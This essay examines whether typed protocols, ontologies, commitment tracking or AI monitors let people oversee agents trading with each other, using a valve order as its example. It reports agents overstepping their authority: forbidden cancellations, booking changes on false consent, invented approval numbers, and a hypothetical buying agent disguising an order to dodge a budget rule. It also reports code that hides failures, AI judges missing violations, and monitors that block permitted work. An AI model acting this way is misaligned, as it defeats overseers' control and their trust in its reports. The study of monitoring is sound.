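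In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) put similar gates around agents in customer-service tasks and measured compliance with the written policies. On telecom tasks, compliance rose from 63.7% to 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 77.2% to 82.5% with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In one airline run without the gates, the agent asked a customer to confirm a passenger's date of birth and treated the "yes" as permission to change the booking. Concordat's gate looks only for words such as "yes", so it would have accepted this reply. A structured confirmation, such as a button, would be safer, and Sikaroudi recommends one.

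The order of operations also matters in commercial protocols that already have detailed schemas. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) examines the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard led by Google for purchases by AI agents. The protocol's schemas specify the fields of a checkout but leave the order of operations implicit. If a buyer sends a correction and then completes the purchase without waiting for a reply, the merchant may process the completion first. The merchant could then ship 400 valves to a buyer who had corrected the quantity to 40.

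Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout in Langshaw, a protocol language that can specify which actions must come before another. Langshaw also assigns each field to the role allowed to fill it in. If only the approvals system could set the approval number, the buying agent could not invent "A-2291" within the protocol. Their buying agent completed purchases with Google's sample merchant, though they describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility.

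A protocol can have the right formal properties and still put human review at the wrong point. Bollig and colleagues proved that their method produces programs free of deadlock, meaning that agents never get stuck waiting for one another, and checked the proofs by computer. Yet in their opening example, a human reviews a plan while another agent is already carrying it out. The researchers note this, and their language can make an action wait for approval, but only if whoever writes the protocol includes that requirement.

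A protocol also doesn't determine which permitted branch an agent will prefer. For example, a buying agent under pressure to finish quickly has a reason to choose `small`. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse such choices.

### A well-typed message can be false

Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the reply with the correct one. Most models followed the schema almost perfectly, but the best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from images, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one reply, a model listed "American country music artist" as an occupation where the source supported only "country music artist", and a schema check would not catch this error.

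The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American" and rejecting correct lists in the wrong order. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and newer models with reasoning switched on would probably score higher. The researchers work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. Still, a gap this large means an overseer can't assume a valid message is accurate. Singh and colleagues add that invented values are harder to spot in typed fields than in free text, because they look correct.

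A type check guarantees even less for text fields, because any sentence passes. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns "Service under maintenance", which agents often mistake for the answer they requested. If the supplier's delivery notice has a text field called `result`, a notice with that message in the field passes the check. Restricting the field to a fixed list of values, such as "shipped", "delayed" and "refused", would exclude the message.

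### Where typed and untyped parts meet

Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced gradual typing in 2006 for programs that declare types in some parts but not others. Where a value passes from an untyped part into a typed one, the compiler inserts a check. In the valve order, the buying agent's model is the untyped part and the supplier's stock program is the typed part. If a check between them confirms that `quantity` is a whole number, the stock program can then rely on that.

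Philip Wadler and Robert Findler proved in 2009 that when such a check fails, blame never falls on the more precisely typed side. This helps an investigator find where the bad value came from, but the typed side can still be wrong.

Some languages don't check types while a program runs. TypeScript, for instance, removes its types beforehand, so a wrong value from outside can get far into the program before it causes a visible error, if it ever does. The same can happen when an MCP client skips the recommended check on a tool's structured results.

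In agent protocols, this boundary can fall within a single message. Of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classified, only MCP and agents.json (a format for describing existing web services to models) have purely structured payloads. They describe others, including Agora, as hybrid. In XFlow, a value from a model starts as "proposed", becomes "validated" after the schema check, and becomes "committed" only when it meets a further condition, which can include a person's consent. An approval number in the right form could therefore stay "validated" until someone looks it up.

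### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 even though a written interface specification covered the data that sent it off course. The spacecraft fired its thrusters regularly, and software on the ground calculated the effect of each firing for the navigators. The specification required these results in newton-seconds, but the software supplied them in pound-seconds, so the navigators' figures were too low by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. Later estimates put the actual altitude at 57 km, and the spacecraft needed at least 80 km to survive.

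For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use these files because of format errors and mistakes in the data on the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers fixed those faults. Within about a week of getting readable files, the navigators saw signs that the numbers were wrong, but nobody identified the unit error until six days after the spacecraft was lost. The unit error was harder to find than the earlier faults because it changed what the numbers meant without making the files unusable.

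An ordinary type check wouldn't have helped, since both quantities are numbers. Some languages, such as F#, can include units in types and reject a program that mixes them. But the two organisations were exchanging a file, and F#'s units aren't kept when data is written to a file. A unit field would have helped only if the software had filled it in correctly, and software written without regard to the specification might have written "newton-seconds" next to a number in a different unit.

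An independent figure would have been a better check. The spacecraft calculated the same velocity changes correctly and transmitted them to Earth, and NASA's investigators thought that comparing the two sets of figures early might have uncovered the problem. The navigators didn't know the spacecraft's data existed until long after launch. The manufacturer could do a similar check by weighing a delivery of 400 valves, which would expose a mix-up between valves and boxes.

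The specification did not prevent the loss because nobody enforced it. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) reported that neither the programmers nor the testers had used it properly, and the investigators found no sign of a complete end-to-end test. They also cited too few navigators, poor training and concerns raised by email instead of through the formal reporting system. NASA's statement at the time, carried by SpaceNews, attributed the loss to the failure to detect the error rather than to the error itself.

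### Being liberal in what you accept

Internet engineers long followed a rule, later called the robustness principle, that seems to favour agents that can handle any input. An early specification of the Internet Protocol advised that software should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". The stated reason was that people might interpret the specification differently. Many engineers credit the principle with helping the internet to grow.

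In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against applying the robustness principle so broadly. They agree that software should survive defects and attacks, but they object to tolerating messages that the specification doesn't provide for, and especially to processing them according to the sender's "inferred intent". Once receivers tolerate an error, its sender has no reason to fix it, and new receivers must tolerate it too. For example, some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, so every client had to avoid sending a message that the specification allowed.

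In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi recommend that software stop with a fatal error when it receives a message the specification doesn't cover, so that someone notices the fault. This works only if many receivers are strict and developers can update their software quickly. Strictness can also shut people out, and Thomson and Schinazi accept that leniency is useful early in a protocol's life. BGP, which routes traffic between networks, shows that strictness can go too far. Its specification required networks to reset a connection after any invalid update, and many operators ignored the requirement. A later version specified precise, often milder, responses to different errors. The Internet Architecture Board approved RFC 9413 with broad but not unanimous support.

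The RFC doesn't mention language models, so applying its argument to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If the buying agent mistakenly names a field `qty`, a language model at the supplier will probably work out what it means and ship the valves, so the manufacturer never learns of the fault. Models at other suppliers may handle the same mistake differently, whereas a quirk in older internet software at least behaved the same way every time.

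Software around models already hides faults like this. When a model returns an empty reply, the agent frameworks CrewAI and LangChain usually crash, according to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026). A crash is noticeable, but Gemini CLI silently dropped the user's latest prompt and carried on until its developers added a workaround. Models also write code that hides faults. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that guessed a column's name wrongly and added so much error handling that its program reported zero customers instead of failing.

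A lenient receiver can still leave traces of a failure. The simulation script in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) repairs malformed JSON. After ten failed attempts by default, it can record the choice "GREEN" with an error message in the field for reasons. An auditor would catch this by reading the reasons, but not by counting only the choices. The researchers saw no such failures with their main model.

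Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) report the best measurements in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They sent 15 public research databases requests containing plausible mistakes, and 11 silently mishandled at least one. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, in one case 691 times too large. The database is the lenient receiver here, and the agent passes on the error. In separate tests with planted faults, agents built on seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs.

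Since nothing in such a reply looks wrong, the researchers' system sends extra queries. For conditions $A$ and $B$, correct counts must satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A).$$

Suppose a catalogue lists 900 DN25 valves, but its search ignores the filter for brass. It returns 900 brass valves and 900 that aren't brass, which can't both be right with only 900 valves in total. In tests, warning the agents about failed checks barely helped, and 70.1% of answers were still wrong. When the system withheld the suspect count instead, the share of wrong answers fell to 1.7%. With three newer GPT-5.6 models, it fell similarly, from 70.2% to 0.5%.

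A strict schema can catch one of these mistakes more simply. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real databases with one filter name changed, and 89.8% of answers were wrong. Rejecting any request with a parameter that the database didn't list lowered that share to 21.0%, about as low as with their full system. The same check would reject `qty` in the valve order. It would not catch a mistyped date, because the parameter's name is still valid.

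Stricter checks leave more tasks unanswered. When a quarter of tasks had faults, the full system answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% for an unguarded agent. Someone has to handle the remaining third, which could mean several hundred stalled orders a month for a purchasing department.

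## Can a shared vocabulary fix what messages mean?

A receiver that rejects every unlisted field can still misread a listed one. Suppose the manufacturer's €5,000 rule applies to the total including tax, and the buying agent orders 350 valves at a `unit_price` of €14. The agent calculates a total of €4,900 and sends the order without approval. Both companies use the same schema and every message passes validation, but the supplier's prices exclude 20% tax, so the invoice comes to €5,880.

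A shared ontology could close this gap. In the form described by Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, each term gets a name, an explanation for human readers, and logical conditions on its use. In a notation close to Gruber's, part of an ontology for valve orders might look like this:

```
(define-relation UNIT-PRICE (?order ?amount)
  "The price of one valve, before tax."
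  :def (and (order ?order)
            (money ?amount)
            (not (includes-tax ?amount))))

(define-class BOX (?thing)
  "A carton of ten valves."
  :def (and (package ?thing)
            (= (valves-in ?thing) 10)))

(define-class LARGE-ORDER (?order)
  "An order that a person must approve."
  :iff-def (and (order ?order)
                (> (total-with-tax ?order) 5000)))
```

The conditions after `:def` must hold for anything that goes by the name. Those after `:iff-def` also work in the other direction, so anything that meets them belongs to the class:

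$$\text{LargeOrder}(x) \iff \text{Order}(x) \land \text{TotalWithTax}(x) > 5000$$

A reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from definitions and facts, can use these to find contradictions and infer new facts. If the supplier's catalogue marks €14 as including tax and its quote gives the same amount as a `UNIT-PRICE`, the reasoner reports a contradiction. It can infer 4,000 valves from "400 boxes". Given the total with tax, it can also classify the order for 350 valves as a `LARGE-ORDER`, even though neither agent labelled it as one.

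OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, can't multiply a quantity by a price any more than JSON Schema can, so an ordinary program would have to calculate that total first. Gruber's system, Ontolingua, translated definitions into the languages of several reasoning tools, none of which could handle everything that Ontolingua's notation could express. When Ontolingua couldn't translate a condition, it notified the user and continued with the rest. The manufacturer would want to check that the approval rule hadn't been left out.

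The explanations in quotation marks are for people, and the reasoner ignores them. Gruber also points out that the programmers are really the ones who commit to using the terms consistently. If the supplier's programmer puts a tax-inclusive price into `UNIT-PRICE` and marks it as excluding tax, the reasoner does not detect the error.

### Messages that state their own purpose

Even with every term defined, "400 valves at €14" could be a question, an offer or an order. In the 1990s, researchers designed languages in which each message carried a label for its purpose, called a performative. The idea came from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. The best-known of these languages were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Here is a FIPA message from the supplier's agent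 about its stock:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name supplier)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content "((= (stock dn25) 900))"
  :ontology valve-trade
  :language fipa-sl)
```

If the label were `query-if`, the same content would be a question. The message also names the ontology that defines `stock`. An A2A skill entry instead contains a free-text description that the buyer's model has to interpret.

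FIPA (2002) gave each performative a formal meaning. Agent $i$ may inform agent $j$ of a statement $\varphi$ only if

$$B_i\varphi \;\land\; \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi).$$

$B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$, $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ is unsure but leans one way. So the supplier's agent may send the message above only if it believes that 900 valves are in stock and doesn't believe that the buying agent already has a view on whether they are.

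The second half of the condition restricts one safeguard, in which the supplier's agent restates an order before acting on it. The buying agent already knows what it ordered, so a plain restatement breaks FIPA's rule for `inform`. Another FIPA performative, `confirm`, doesn't fit either, because the sender may use it only if it believes the receiver is uncertain. The supplier's agent would have to report its own interpretation instead, such as "I have recorded an order for 400 valves."

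### A meaning that outsiders can't check

The first half of the condition is a bigger problem for oversight, because it concerns what the supplier's agent believes. Suppose the warehouse has only 300 valves. The manufacturer can find that out, but the supplier's agent still followed the rule if it sincerely believed there were 900, so the dispute is then about what the agent believed.

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) observed that checking a message's syntax is trivial, but nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs to a program. In *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (2000) described the goal as defining messages' meaning so that an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms. FIPA's standard leaves conformance testing as an unsolved problem. It also does not cover agents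 that have reasons to be insincere, which excludes much of commerce.

In the 1999 paper, Wooldridge proposed to define knowledge by the states a program can be in. A program knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every situation that it can't tell apart from the present one:

$$K_i\varphi \text{ holds in } s \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every } s' \text{ with } s' \sim_i s$$

Under this definition, the supplier's stock program knows that the warehouse has 900 valves if it stores the number 900 only when that is true. Someone with the code could prove this, but the manufacturer doesn't have the code. If a language model wrote the message, the proof would also have to cover a network with billions of learned weights. The definition is therefore more useful to the supplier's engineers, for the conventional parts of their software, than to an overseer on the manufacturer's side.

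Munindar Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, went further and argued that even someone who knows how an agent works can't uniquely determine its beliefs. He thought the whole approach was mistaken because communication is public. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the bidder meant it, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises the charge.

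### Commitments in place of beliefs

Singh defines messages by the commitments they create. An agent that informs another of $\varphi$ commits itself to $\varphi$ being true. It also commits itself to being sincere and, towards the wider group, to having grounds for what it says. Singh concedes that agents in an open system can't safely judge each other's sincerity. But the manufacturer can check the main commitment, that $\varphi$ is true, by counting valves. If there are 300 in the warehouse, the supplier's agent has broken that commitment, whatever it believed.

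Singh's notation records the debtor (who owes something), the creditor (to whom), the group within which they deal, and what the debtor owes. Later work replaced or supplemented the group with an explicit condition. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, a collection of position statements by nine researchers, describe this version, which is usually written

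$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result}).$$

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition is true. The supplier's offer of 400 valves might create this commitment:

$$C(\text{supplier}, \text{manufacturer}, \text{approved order arrives}, \text{400 valves delivered by 15 March})$$

Here is how it could develop, along with the manufacturer's commitment to pay:

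| Date | Recorded event | Supplier's commitment to deliver | Manufacturer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Supplier offers 400 valves at €14 before tax | Created, waiting for an approved order | None |
| 2 March | Buying agent accepts and cites a valid approval | Condition met, delivery due by 15 March | Created: €6,720 within 30 days of delivery |
| 10 March | Manufacturer's warehouse scans in 400 valves | Discharged | Condition met, payment due by 9 April |
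| 8 April | Bank transfers €6,720 | Closed | Discharged |

If only 350 valves have arrived by the end of 15 March, the supplier has violated its commitment. The manufacturer could also release the supplier from the remaining 50, in which case an auditor would find a recorded release instead of a violation.

A monitor can keep this table up to date using a list of events and a clock, without information about either agent's reasons for acting. But it needs access to the events. Without the warehouse scans, it can't tell a delivery from a violation. The two companies' records can also disagree. If the supplier withdraws its offer while the acceptance is on its way, the manufacturer may record a binding commitment and the supplier none. Amit Chopra and colleagues report formalising the operations on commitments in a way that avoids such mismatches.

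### What commitments leave out

The meaning of the entry "400 valves delivered" still depends on whether the supplier counts single valves or boxes, so commitments need an ontology too. In the 2013 collection, Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti note that researchers had worked on the purposes of messages but had done little to formalise their content.

A commitment also doesn't show whether the agent had the power to make it. In the same collection, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubt that commitments alone are enough and suggest that some protocols also need concepts such as institutional power and entitlement. In the valve order, the buying agent can send an acceptance for €5,600 even if the purchasing manager hasn't authorised it to bind the company.

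*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) deals with this by recording delegation explicitly. Certain messages create, transfer or discharge obligations, and the records let an auditor trace an obligation from agent to agent and check that no agent took on more than its authority allowed. The people or companies the agents act for remain legally responsible. An auditor could follow the valve order back from the warehouse agent to the manager if every company in the chain keeps such records.

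Frank Dignum objects that a commitment doesn't make an agent do anything, and that the link between what agents have promised and how they behave is undefined unless some institution enforces it. That is true, but it matters less for investigating violations than for preventing them. An investigator can use a violated commitment to identify which company failed to deliver, even if nobody prevented the violation, but stopping an unapproved order requires a monitor that can block it.

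### Do language models keep track of their promises?

An agent that makes commitments must also remember them and know who can cancel them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using six language models as assistants in a company chat. In each episode, a team member asks the assistant to do something, such as place an order or book a room, once a condition holds, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, somebody cancels the request. Under the study's rule, only the creditor (the person to whom the promise was made), or someone authorised by the creditor or company policy, may release the assistant. A manager can't do so on the basis of rank alone.

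There were 1,440 scripted episodes, of which 1,080 counted towards the results. In half of them, the assistant's instructions included a paragraph stating who could cancel a request. Each cell below gives the result without that policy, then with it, for four of the models:

| Model | Acted although the creditor had directly cancelled | Dropped the promise on an unauthorised person's word, without asking | Handled correctly |
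|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% → 75% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% → 0% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% → 36% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% |

The smallest model in the table typically acknowledged the cancellation, then carried out the task a few turns later when the condition came true. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely did this, but they obeyed cancellations too readily. Without the policy, they dropped the promise after a direct cancellation from a colleague of the creditor in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. In the valve order, this would be like the supplier's agent abandoning the delivery because someone in the supplier's own warehouse told it to.

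Some of the dropped promises in the table were forgotten. Without the policy, the six models failed to carry out between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one type of task left out information the models needed.

Telling the models the policy helped with unauthorised cancellations but did little to stop them acting on cancelled promises, an error that got worse for GPT-6 Luna. Knowing whether a promise still stood did help with that error. When Wei and colleagues had models keep a ledger of their commitments, four out of five stopped acting on cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

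This is the best evidence here that explicit commitments improve what language models do, although the creditors were simulated colleagues in one company, not agents of another firm. The models also wrote their own ledgers, and an overseer would want a ledger that the agent can't alter unnoticed. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes something closer to that. Its agents negotiate, report on and verify commitments through standard messages, with guards on updates. The commitments form a graph, so when one ends, the agents close or release those that supported it. If the manufacturer cancelled the valves, the warehouse agent's obligation to pack them would end too.

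### Why so few systems used these languages

The researchers in the 2013 collection call their field's impact "somewhat muted" and say its community had failed to grow much. They agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems and that meaning should rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, but they didn't agree on which social concepts to use. According to Jones and Artikis, FIPA invited alternatives to the mental approach in about 2001 and received some, but still made the mental approach its standard.

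Fixed performatives also poorly fit the variety of real applications. In their lecture slides *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) say that the standard meanings were rarely adequate, so developers added further, undocumented layers of meaning. For an overseer, this may be worse than free text, because a label such as `inform` looks precise while the meaning that matters is hidden in a developer's code. In the 2013 collection, Munindar Singh recommended giving up on a general-purpose language and letting each community define its own.

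Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited use of KQML and FIPA-ACL largely to their dependence on handcrafted ontologies, which made them rigid and hard to scale. OWL-S, an ontology for describing web services, was also complex and hard to maintain, and it didn't fit well with ordinary web interfaces. Dignum adds that many applications never needed the flexibility these languages offered. For example, two companies that trade the same valves every month can agree on a fixed protocol instead.

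These explanations are plausible, but researchers gave them in hindsight, and none of the researchers measured how many hours an ontology took to build or maintain. More modest vocabularies have done better. The European standard for electronic invoices, EN 16931, defines an item's net price as excluding value-added tax and has separate totals with and without tax. It also requires a code for the unit of each quantity, which can distinguish single items from boxes. Most of its definitions are in ordinary language, so a reasoner can do little with them, but they would have settled the dispute over the 350 valves.

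### Unnecessary, or finally affordable?

Some people conclude from the success of language models that agents no longer need ontologies. Bădică and colleagues describe natural language as a universal medium for coordination between agents. Even without a written definition, a model has been trained on enough invoices to guess that companies usually quote each other prices before tax, and it can request clarification when the meaning is unclear.

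This argument is strong when applied to the agents but much weaker when applied to the people supervising them, and Bădică and colleagues' own comparison with older knowledge-based systems shows why. Developers could inspect and edit the knowledge in those systems and trace an answer back through the rules. A language model's knowledge is implicit in its weights. If the manufacturer puts a definition of "price" in the prompt, the model can use it in that session, but the definition doesn't permanently change the model. The manufacturer can also only infer from the result whether the model applied the definition to a particular order.

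The opposite conclusion is that language models reduce the work of building ontologies enough to make them practical. For the old systems, people had to extract knowledge from experts and enter it largely by hand, a problem Bădică and colleagues call the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Language models can now do part of this work. In 2025, Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues had three models draft ontologies from written requirements. Their benchmark covered ten ontologies and 100 questions that should be answerable from the drafts. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with one of their prompting methods, did significantly better than novice ontology engineers, though the researchers found common mistakes and uneven quality. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

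Models can also align ontologies by matching equivalent terms, such as one company's "net price" and another's "unit price". Zhangcheng Qiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system of language-model agents nearly matched the best existing methods on simple alignment tasks and outperformed them on complex ones. An overseer would still have to check the results. If a model matches 300 terms and gets 97% right, nine are wrong, and a program that relies on the alignment will apply those nine errors to every order. But a person can review the 300 matches once, which is far less work than reviewing a model's interpretation of each message.

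Another approach keeps the model but limits the messages it can send to other agents. In *G2CP* (2026), specialised agents communicate only through formal operations on a knowledge graph, and a language model chooses which operation to send. The paper reports tests on 500 synthetic and 21 real industrial scenarios, and offers proofs that the protocol is deterministic and auditable. Those properties would let an auditor establish exactly what the buying agent asked for, but not whether it was the right request, because the model still chooses what to send.

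Even when definitions are easier to draft, the manufacturer and supplier still have to agree on them. Gruber left open how groups of people reach consensus on definitions, and the supplier may have commercial reasons to prefer prices that exclude tax or quantities in boxes. The manufacturer can keep the negotiation short by defining only the terms that its own rules depend on. For the €5,000 rule, those are the price, the quantity and its unit, the currency, the tax, and what counts as an approval. The agents can discuss everything else about the valves in free text.

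## Could an AI monitor read free text well enough instead?

If the manufacturer's contract defines only the terms its rules depend on, the agents can still write free text about everything else, and someone has to read it. A language model that could read all of that text accurately could presumably read the orders too, so the manufacturer might not need a contract at all.

### The case for an AI reader

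Using an AI to monitor free text requires nothing from suppliers. A manufacturer with fifty suppliers could have a model read every message its agents exchange with them, including messages from suppliers that will never publish a schema. A purchasing manager reviewing a flagged message will also find a sentence easier to read than braces and field names.

A model can read far more than people can. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note that tests of agents can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, too many to review manually. They built AI scanners to search records of agents' test runs for flaws in the tests, such as broken tools or answers left where an agent could find them. The scanners found problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that the human reviewers would have struggled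 to identify without help.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many records someone must check, without finding a violation, to be confident that violations are rare. If a reader notices a share $s$ of violations and the true violation rate is $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ records is $(1 - sr)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - sr)}.$$

A person who notices 80% of violations needs to read about 75 records to rule out a violation rate of 5%, and a scanner that detects only half needs about 120. Violations in the valve trade would be much rarer. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 messages, the person would need to read about 37,000 messages, or about 1,250 hours of work at two minutes each. The scanner would need about 60,000. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone could review those roughly 600 flags in 20 hours. A scanner that misses more violations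 than a person can therefore still be more useful, because it can check far more messages.

A model can also notice intentions that no field records. Suppose the buying agent orders 300 valves for €4,200, which needs no approval, and adds, "Please invoice these as spare parts, so they come out of the maintenance budget." Every field is valid, and the €5,000 rule doesn't cover how the supplier describes the goods. A model that read the sentence would probably flag it. A contract with no free-text field would block the request, unless the agents had another way to communicate. But the overseer would never learn that the buying agent had tried to make it.

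### Who wants agents to use human language

The best-known advocate of keeping AI readable is probably Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Suleyman thinks people must be able to control AI models in language they understand, rather than in the "vector math" that models use internally to process words. He thinks this is worth some loss of capability. In the same year, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes similarly urged developers not to lose the chance to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering.

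In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, draft rules for the company's own MAI models. According to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026), the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes clauses that forbid a model to obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. None of the clauses Hennis describes specifies the language agents must use with each other, although a model that sent messages no auditor could read would have trouble complying with them. The draft doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft was not yet using it in training.

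These arguments apply to unreadable messages, but typed messages can be made readable. A simple program can display the typed valve order as "400 ball valves DN25 at €14.00 each, €5,600 in total, approval A-2291", the same way every time. Turning "Same as last month but double it" into a quantity and a price requires inference. A company that wants its managers to read ordinary sentences can therefore have its agents exchange typed fields and use a program to convert them into sentences for the managers.

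### How accurately do models judge what agents did?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares an AI judge with a simple rule check on 2,160 customer-service episodes from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one episode, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that airline policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode.

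The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict in 98.2% of episodes when it assessed them twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database in only 56.2%. Two people also labelled 120 episodes independently and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| AI judge, with or without the policy document | 0 or 1 |
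| Stronger AI judge | 5 |
| Stronger AI judge with the policy document | 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes |
| Rule check, with no AI model | 11 |

Eleven cases are too few for precise estimates. Catching 5 of 11 is compatible with a true catch rate between about 17% and 77%. The stronger judge and the rule check also didn't differ significantly in their overall agreement with the human labels.

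The rule check had an unfair advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a change to the database. The check only had to compare that with whether a change had occurred. A company running a real service wouldn't have this information, but for the €5,000 rule, a contract provides something similar by stating in advance that a large order must not go through without an approval. The check also doesn't test whether the change was the right one, so it would pass an order for 4,000 valves when the task called for 400.

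Xiao and colleagues found that when a second model judged each tool call, the agent completed few of the permitted tasks. The stronger judge's trouble with the policy document resembles this result. A model given the rules may apply them too readily, and a purchasing department would soon switch off a monitor that stopped most of its valid orders.

Other measurements are also discouraging. Im cites a study by Advani of 9,876 runs from the same benchmark, in which judges scored at most 0.65 at separating failed runs from successful ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run looks more suspicious to the judge than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Im also cites Mohammadi, who found that when an agent's final answer was correct, judges noticed only 45% of the mistakes made along the way. The €5,600 valve order is that kind of case, because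 the right goods arrive and only the approval is missing.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared AI judges with people on whether agents had behaved safely. The judges and the people disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases for one model and 23% to 41% for another, depending on the language of the task. These rates were higher than in tests of ordinary chat. In one task, the judge recognised that the agent had started to carry out a malicious request but still classed the result as an outright refusal.

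Judges do much better on some narrower questions. The model that labelled types of failure for Cemri and colleagues agreed closely with human annotators. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of agents under banking rules, two AI judges from different model families looked for messages that claimed more than the agent had done. They also agreed closely with the human labels, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.90 after the author corrected nine of those labels. The performance of the scanners built by Mohl and colleagues varied widely between benchmarks, types of flaw and models, and the scanners missed some cases. The people who graded the 742 test records could see the scanners' output, which may have made their grades match it more often.

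Because these results are so uneven, a company would have to test a monitor on its own rules and messages. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses a standard that others could copy. An AI judge's results count only if more than 75% of its flags are right, it catches more than 75% of real cases, and its agreement with human labels (kappa) exceeds 0.60. But a monitor can reach 75% correct flags much more easily in a test set where a third of the cases are violations than in a year of messages where one in 10,000 is.

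It is less clear whether longer records make judges less accurate. In the work on failure attribution, models almost never found the decisive step in the longest logs. But Im's judge missed the forbidden changes whether it read a shortened transcript or the complete one, so length was probably not its main problem. Mohl and colleagues cite a study by Tu and colleagues in which adding full transcripts of agents' runs raised the share of benchmark flaws a model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. There seem to be no comparable figures on how accuracy changes with the number of agents. τ²-bench has one agent talking to one customer, whereas the valve order may pass through a buying agent, a supplier's agent and a warehouse agent, each with its own context.

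### Problems a better model may not solve

The stronger judge in Im's study caught five violations where the weaker one caught at most one, and newer models will probably do better. But however well a monitor reads, it can't tell from the text alone whether the purchasing manager issued approval A-2291, and the same sentence can still mean different things to the agents and the monitor.

The banking study has two examples of this. After a possible match in a screening check, the bank's manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer "is under standard processing". The judges often labelled this as misleading, which is fair if you don't know the wording was compulsory. *The Harness Is the Model* also reports that the first instructions to the judge and the first coding sheet for the human reviewer both left out an identity check that the bank's system had already run. That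 omission led to the nine human labels that were later corrected, so people also misjudge messages when they lack the records.

A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agents, especially if it runs on the same model. Two readers that each miss 5% of violations will together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same ones because the same excuses convince both. Researchers have found that AI judges tend to favour text written by their own model, which is one reason to use a monitor from a different model family. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

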